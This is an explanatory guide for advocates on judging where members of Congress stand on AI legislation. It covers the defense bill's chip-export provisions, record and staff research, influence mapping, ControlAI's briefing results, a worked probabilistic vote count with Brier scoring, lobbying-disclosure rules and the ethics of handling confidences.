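The defense bill is again Congress's most likely way to pass AI legislation before the year ends. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The current dispute is about selling AI chips to China, and blocking state AI laws does not seem to be part of the negotiations.

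As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned the export of some of the most powerful chips to China, while the House's version had nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a chance to block some chip sales, so restricting chip sales has support in both parties.

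Negotiators had not announced a final text by early December. If they include the chip restrictions, members will vote on them together with a pay raise for the armed forces. A Republican who wants to sell chips to China might still vote yes, just as Greene, who wanted to cut taxes, voted for a tax bill that included a ban on state AI laws.

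## How advocates can find out where a member stands

A vote on the defense bill will reveal very little about a senator's views on AI, so advocates have to compare what the senator has said and signed with what her aides and colleagues say about her. The same methods work whether an advocate wants to ban superintelligence or wants Congress to leave AI companies alone.

### Four separate questions

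A member's position has four separate parts: what she believes, how much it matters to her, what she will say and how she will vote. A senator may believe that AI could escape human control but care more about farm prices. She may also keep quiet because President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). She could still vote for an AI off-switch bill because a friend sponsored it.

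| What to find out | Best evidence | A neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes | Remarks nobody prompted, repeated over time | "What do you expect the most capable AI systems to do in the next ten years, good or bad?" |
| How much it matters to her | The time, staff and favors she has spent on it | "What would you put aside to work on this?" |
| What she will say | Her own recorded words | "What would you be comfortable saying about this in public?" |
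| How she will vote | A commitment on a particular text | "If this text came up next week, how would you vote, and what could change that?" |

Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote on X in November that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. She was also an original supporter of the House bill for a ban. This leaves little doubt about what she will say or how she would vote. It is less clear what she would give up for the ban if party leaders wanted to spend January on something else.

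The wording and order of questions affect the answers. "Do you agree that companies are gambling with our lives?" and "Do you agree that we can't let China win?" both encourage a yes. An advocate should ask every office the same open questions, and ask them before explaining her own view. Otherwise the office may repeat her arguments, and she may mistake them for the member's opinion.

It is also worth asking in every meeting whose judgment the member trusts on AI. She can answer easily because she doesn't have to commit to anything, and her answer may help predict her vote even if she has no opinion about AI yet.

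### What the public record shows

Members usually have only a few minutes each at a hearing, so their questions are a clue to what matters to them. At the House roundtable in April, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images with someone's likeness, according to Rep. Dave Min's office. An advocate could open a meeting with either man by asking about the subject he raised. But these questions don't show that the two men are unconcerned about losing control of AI. An aide may have written the question, or a colleague may already have asked the one the member had planned.

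Transcripts are most useful when a member says more than he needed to. At the June 2025 hearing on China, Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", Transformer reported. If he had cared only about beating China, he would have had no reason to include American systems. Reading the whole exchange matters because a frightened remark, such as Dusty Johnson's at the same hearing, may lead to a question about winning the race.

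To find relevant bills, an advocate can start with a list such as Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which groups them by subject. That edition dates from 3 August, before Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their ban, so she should also check the official record at Congress.gov, which shows who cosponsored each bill and when. Members who joined on the first day probably knew the sponsor or the subject. Someone who joined the week after a frightening news story may have been responding to it.

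Cosponsors may also understand the bill differently from the advocate. The Standard describes the House version of the ban as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields, which is narrower than the definition in the sponsors' summary. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so a member could support the FRONTIER Act but think the pause covers too many companies. An advocate should ask about a specific text and bring a copy.

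Letters show what a member will support publicly, but some take more commitment than others. Josh Hawley's 16 questions to OpenAI, which LaCasse reported, took more commitment than being the thirtieth to sign a colleague's letter. Members can also have other reasons for writing. Hendrix and Jackson note that Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, was seeking to chair the House Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee when she led a letter to the Department of Homeland Security's technology contractors. She may have been motivated both by deep concern about surveillance and by wanting the job.

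Their tracker is a good model for keeping records because it gives members' exact words with a date and a link to the source. It is also careful about the subject of each statement. In November, for example, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked who in the government had weighed in before Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after pressure from Trump. Recording this as "will break with Trump on AI" would be claiming too much, because Curtis publicly questioned the administration about one company and may not do the same over an off switch.

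Local newspapers and radio stations are worth searching because members explain their positions to their own voters there. A senator who rarely mentions AI in Washington may have talked about it for ten minutes on a farm radio show. The interviewer usually chooses the subject, though, and in 2026 it was often a data center. Records should therefore note whether the member brought up AI herself. Three articles quoting the same speech count as one piece of evidence.

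### Aides, constituents and colleagues

Aides can explain what the public record leaves out. They may know that a senator signed a letter as a favor, or that she has asked for a memo on rogue AI. Some offices and committees have had a specialist. Kiri Wagstaff, who had worked on machine learning for NASA, advised Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, on AI in 2023 and 2024 (Wagstaff 2026, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*). Serena Booth, a computer scientist, advised the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (Booth, *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*).

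An AI specialist in a senator's office can judge a technical argument but may not know how the senator will vote. The legislative director may know that but understand little about AI. Aides can also confuse their own opinions with their employer's, so advocates can politely ask, "Has she said that, or is it your impression?"

Advocates don't need a large organization to meet congressional aides. Orpheus, an advocate, had about 50 to 70 such meetings in May and June 2023, or more than one per working day, according to *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath.

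A constituent can ask a member a question at a public meeting and get an answer on the record. Short, specific questions work best, such as "Would you vote to require an off switch?" Members tend to say what the questioner seems to want, so it helps if people with opposite views ask the same question in different towns. Even a form letter in reply to a constituent is useful, because the member's office has approved its wording.

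Mass emails are meant to pressure members and are a poor way to learn their views. In Britain, more than 10,000 emails produced an estimated five to ten signatures for one campaign on superintelligence.

Colleagues may know a member's private position better than anyone outside her office, but they also have their own interests. A sponsor who wants momentum may describe a polite conversation as a promise, and an opponent may describe the same conversation as a refusal. Greg Landsman's remark that Speaker Mike Johnson doesn't care about AI is a political rival's opinion, and advocates should label it that way in their notes. Asking a colleague what the member said is safer than asking what the member thinks.

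### Mapping whom a member follows

An influence map lists the people whose judgment a member is likely to trust on a subject. Advocates can find possible names in four kinds of public information.

- **Cosponsorship:** Count how often she has cosponsored each colleague's bills. Christian Fong's threshold of ten bills over three Congresses, or five across party lines, is a reasonable place to start. One AI bill is usually too little to go on. The FRONTIER Act had only four cosponsors besides its two leaders in September, according to WLRN.
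- **Committees:** Look for a colleague she trusts who has worked on AI, and for the chair or ranking member of a committee they share.
- **State delegation:** Members from one state share voters, governors and local employers, and they may work together even when they belong to different parties.
- **Former staff:** Check where her senior aides worked before and where her former aides are now. Her chief of staff may still call an old employer for advice.

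Lobbying records can help advocates find out whom a member might listen to. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed by Jeffrey Starr covers work on AI bills, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". It lists six lobbyists with their earlier jobs. One is Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Others have worked for Representative Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, and for the Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and John Fetterman. The report shows which lobbyists might have access to those offices, but it doesn't list the members they met or show whether the lobbyists supported each bill.

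Suppose a Republican senator has cosponsored 12 of Senator X's bills, sits on a committee with Senator Y, and has a chief of staff who used to work for Senator Z. An advocate might guess that she follows X on AI. He should then ask her legislative director whose judgment she trusts on AI, without suggesting a name. If the director names Y, the advocate should revise his guess. The senator agrees with X on most other issues, but Y may know much more about AI.

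The director could also be wrong, or could name someone impressive instead of the person the senator actually listens to. The advocate can ask Y's office which colleagues come to Y with questions about AI, without repeating what the director said. The advocate can also look for past votes on which Y broke with the party. If the senator broke with it too, that is better evidence that she follows Y than many votes on which every Republican agreed, though she and Y may simply have had the same reasons.

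New members have no cosponsorship record, so advocates need other evidence. According to Hendrix and Jackson, twenty-five incoming House members endorsed the November letter about Google's treatment of schools, which suggests that they were willing to follow Casar and the other senior Democrats who led it. Advocates may learn more from new members' former jobs, campaign advisers and first hires.

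### What ControlAI learned in Britain and the United States

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a global ban on superintelligence, has published an unusual amount about its meetings with lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefings she gave to British legislators between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third of the legislators were in the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

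She estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI. They were almost always polite, so she learned to ignore compliments and look for actions, such as offering an introduction, sponsoring an event or signing the group's statement. One in three took a public stand by supporting the campaign. She advises advocates to keep writing to offices that don't reply, since silence may mean only that a busy office missed the message.

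García Martínez recommends testing new arguments on aides because they ask more questions and admit what they don't understand. One aide told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She also looks for assumptions behind a lawmaker's doubts. One lawmaker said that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. That may help persuade him, but it is a poor way to find out what he thinks, because almost anyone would say no. Asking "What do you think the board would do?" would reveal more.

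In 2026 lgonza and a co-author published an assessment of the campaign. They disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. They report that 125 British legislators had signed by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who met ControlAI and weren't already supporters, about 48.5 percent signed. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so many of the others must have come by email or before a meeting began.

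The rate had risen from one in three to nearly one in two. The briefings may have improved, the earlier signatures may have made it safer to sign, or news coverage may have made legislators more worried. ControlAI did not randomly select similar legislators to leave unbriefed as a comparison group, so nobody can say how many would have supported the campaign anyway. The assessment did compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it was among the fastest at recruiting legislators, but it acknowledges that winning signatures is not the same as changing policy.

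A signature on the statement is good evidence of a legislator's public position but weaker evidence of a belief in extinction risk. The statement says that scientists and company executives "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and a legislator can agree that they said so without believing them. But the statement also says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

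Results in Britain may not carry over to Congress. Nearly half of the 93 signers in the UK Parliament sit in the House of Lords, whose members never face election. Members of Congress have to think about primaries and super PACs. On the other hand, each of them has many more aides whom advocates can brief, and an individual senator can do more to advance or block a bill than most British legislators.

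ControlAI's US figures mostly measure access. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about one employee personally briefed 18 members of Congress (about 3 percent) and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. lgonza's assessment gives the same totals for about nine months and 1.2 employees. The group's US page says it has briefed "over 100" members and staff, which readers could easily mistake for 100 members. None of these accounts gives the number who changed their position or promised a vote.

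The group measures its progress in numbers so that employees are less likely to mistake a pleasant conversation for success. In Britain it counts the public statements about extinction or superintelligence that legislators make after a briefing, and Miotti and colleagues put the total at 21. Such counts can still mislead, because a legislator who was about to speak anyway counts the same as one who changed her mind, and an employee who needs a higher number has a reason to visit likely supporters first.

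### A vote count for ten senators

Suppose that in the spring of 2027 the Senate is about to vote on ending debate on an off-switch bill. All 56 Democrats support it, so the sponsors need four Republicans to reach 60. An advocate expects 34 Republicans to vote no and has researched the other ten. The senators and their chances of voting yes are invented.

| Senator | What the advocate learned | Chance of a yes |
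|---|---|---|
| A | Cosponsored the bill, and her legislative director says she will vote to end debate | 90% |
| B | Told a newspaper at home that he would vote for an off switch | 80% |
| C | Leans yes if the sponsors narrow the exception for tests | 70% |
| D | Worries about AI but doesn't want to oppose the president | 30% |
| E | Has studied the bill and is undecided | 50% |
| F | Will probably vote as E does | 50% |
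| G | Will probably vote as E does | 50% |
| H | Will probably vote as E does | 50% |
| I | Her aide was friendly but gave no answer | 20% |
| J | Has argued against new AI rules for years | 10% |

The advocate should start each estimate with how often similar senators have voted against most of their party on similar bills, then adjust it for what she has learned about the individual senator. Senator I gets 20 percent because most Republicans will probably vote no, and a friendly aide hardly changes that. If senators who "leaned yes" in the advocate's earlier counts voted yes only half the time, Senator C's 70 percent is too high.

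Adding up the chances gives the expected number of votes:

0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3 + (4 × 0.5) + 0.2 + 0.1 = 5.0

That is one more than the four votes the sponsors need. If the ten senators decided independently, the chance of getting at least that many would be 86 percent. A spreadsheet can calculate this by adding the probabilities of every combination with four or more yes votes.

But suppose three of the senators, F, G and H, wait for E and always vote as E does. If E votes yes, the sponsors have their four votes. If E votes no, they need four of the other six senators, and they have only a 29 percent chance of getting them. E is equally likely to vote either way, so the sponsors' overall chance of success is half of 100 percent plus half of 29 percent, or about 64 percent. The expected number of votes is still five, but the chance of failure has risen from 14 to 36 percent.

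If F, G and H each had an 80 percent chance of following E, instead of always doing so, the bill's chance would be about 76 percent. In both cases, the vote total is harder to predict than if they all decided separately, because E's choice affects several votes at once.

Shared cues can also help the sponsors, because members who vote together make a surprising win more likely as well as a surprising loss. If three Democrats defected, the bill would need seven of these ten Republicans. Its chance of getting them would be 14 percent if they decided independently and 36 percent if F, G and H always followed E.

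The calculation can also help advocates decide which office to ask for more information. With F, G and H following E, a definite answer from D would move the estimate to 81 or 57 percent, while one from E would move it to 100 or 29 percent. Advocates would therefore learn more from one more conversation with E's office than from three with the offices that are waiting for E.

Other events can move many votes at once. If Trump attacked the bill the night before the vote, most of the chances in the table would fall. The advocate could make one count assuming he attacks it and another assuming he stays silent, then weight each count by how likely she thinks that case is. An absence hurts the sponsors as much as a no vote, because ending debate takes 60 votes however many senators turn up.

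### Scoring the forecast afterwards

The advocate should save a dated copy of her forecast before the vote and not change it. The forecast should name the exact vote, since a senator may vote to end debate and then oppose the bill.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared differences between the forecast for each senator and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. A lower score is better. If A, B and C vote yes, everyone else votes no, and the bill falls one vote short, the errors are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.3 for C and D, 0.5 for E, F, G and H, 0.2 for I and 0.1 for J. Their squares add up to 1.28, so the average over the ten senators is 0.128.

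Giving every senator a 50 percent chance of voting yes would have scored 0.25, and predicting that all ten would vote no would have scored 0.30. The forecast did better than both, but senators E, F, G and H would have added the same amount to its score however they voted, so the score tests only the advocate's judgment of the other six.

She should score the overall forecast separately. If the bill fails, a 64 percent forecast that it would pass scores 0.41 and an 86 percent forecast scores 0.74, where lower is better. Both scores are poor, but the advocate who allowed for the shared cue was less wrong. She can't judge her method from one vote, because even a careful forecast sometimes misses. After many votes, she can check whether about seven in ten of the senators she put at 70 percent voted yes.

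The influence map needs a separate test. F, G and H voted no with E in this example, but so did most Republicans, so the vote is little evidence that the three followed anyone. A vote on which E breaks with the party would be a better test.

A vote count starts from judgment, but it can soon be checked against the Senate's actual vote. Forecasts about distant events are harder to check. Miotti and colleagues estimate that with $50 million a year, they would have about a 10 percent chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence. The LessWrong discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* includes a complaint that a footnote attributes their probabilities mostly to "gut feeling".

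### Lobbying rules and limits on charities

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, asking an aide when a bill will come up is not a lobbying contact, as long as the caller isn't trying to influence the office. If the caller asks the senator to vote for the bill on behalf of a paying client or employer, that counts as a lobbying contact. Volunteers and constituents who speak for themselves don't have to register.

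An organization that employs its own lobbyist generally has to register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm has to register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client or employer and, over three months, spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client or employer on lobbying. Research for those contacts counts toward the 20 percent, so an advocate who spends a month on influence maps and vote counts may reach it with few meetings.

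Groups registered to lobby file a quarterly report that lists how much they spent, which bills they lobbied on, which chambers or agencies they contacted, and the names of their lobbyists.

Charities that can receive tax-deductible donations may lobby, but lobbying can't be a substantial part of what they do. Most can choose a clearer test that limits lobbying spending based on the size of their budget. Under that test, a charity that spends $500,000 a year on its mission could spend up to $100,000 on lobbying, including up to $25,000 on urging the public to contact legislators. Larger charities have higher limits, up to $1 million a year.

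Charities cannot legally support or oppose candidates. A chart that calls one senator "safe" and another "dangerous" could break this rule if a charity publishes it just before an election. Advocates should never discuss a donation and a vote in the same conversation, because offering money for an official act is a crime.

### Confidences, exaggeration and published guesses

An advocate should say at the start of a meeting whom she represents, who pays her and how she will use what she hears. "Off the record" means different things to different people, so a specific agreement is better, such as "I may tell my two colleagues, but I won't quote you." García Martínez once took notes so frantically that a lawmaker became slightly uneasy, perhaps because he had said something he didn't want widely shared. She now writes down only key words.

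An advocate's notes should separate what someone said from what she inferred, and leave out health, family and anything else unrelated to the vote. If she passes one office's confidences to another, even one that wants to know who else is on board, the second office's aides will notice and may decide not to tell her anything they wouldn't want repeated.

Advocates also lose trust when they exaggerate. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a guide for people meeting lawmakers about superintelligence, claims that experts disagree about how large the risk is but that "even the floor is 10%". That is false, since most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. An aide who knows this may stop believing the advocate's true claims too. Advocates don't need to exaggerate, because Don Beyer's argument for taking the risk seriously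 holds even if the chance is only one in 1,000.

The guide also offers lessons from "140+ congressional briefings" by ControlAI. The briefings García Martínez describes in detail were in Britain, and ControlAI's accounts from the spring of 2026 list only 18 members of Congress. An advocate on the other side would also lose trust by telling an aide that any safety rule will hand victory to China. The guide's better advice is that advocates should admit when they don't know something and give every audience the same message. Aides talk to each other, so an advocate who calls a bill tough in one office and harmless in the next may have to explain the inconsistency to both.

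Publishing a guess about a member can do more damage than making one privately. If a website lists an undecided senator as an opponent of a bill, her supporters may congratulate her, which will make it harder for her to vote yes. If it lists her as in favor, a super PAC may look for a primary challenger. The guess may also be wrong, as the NOTUS editor discovered when press offices objected to her labels. A published vote count can also change the vote, because members have less reason to take a risk for a bill that seems certain to lose.

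Advocates can avoid most of this by publishing only members' own words, with dates and links, and by giving each office a way to correct mistakes. They should keep any probabilities they assign to members' votes private until after the vote. If a member's record contains nothing about advanced AI, the accurate entry is "unknown".
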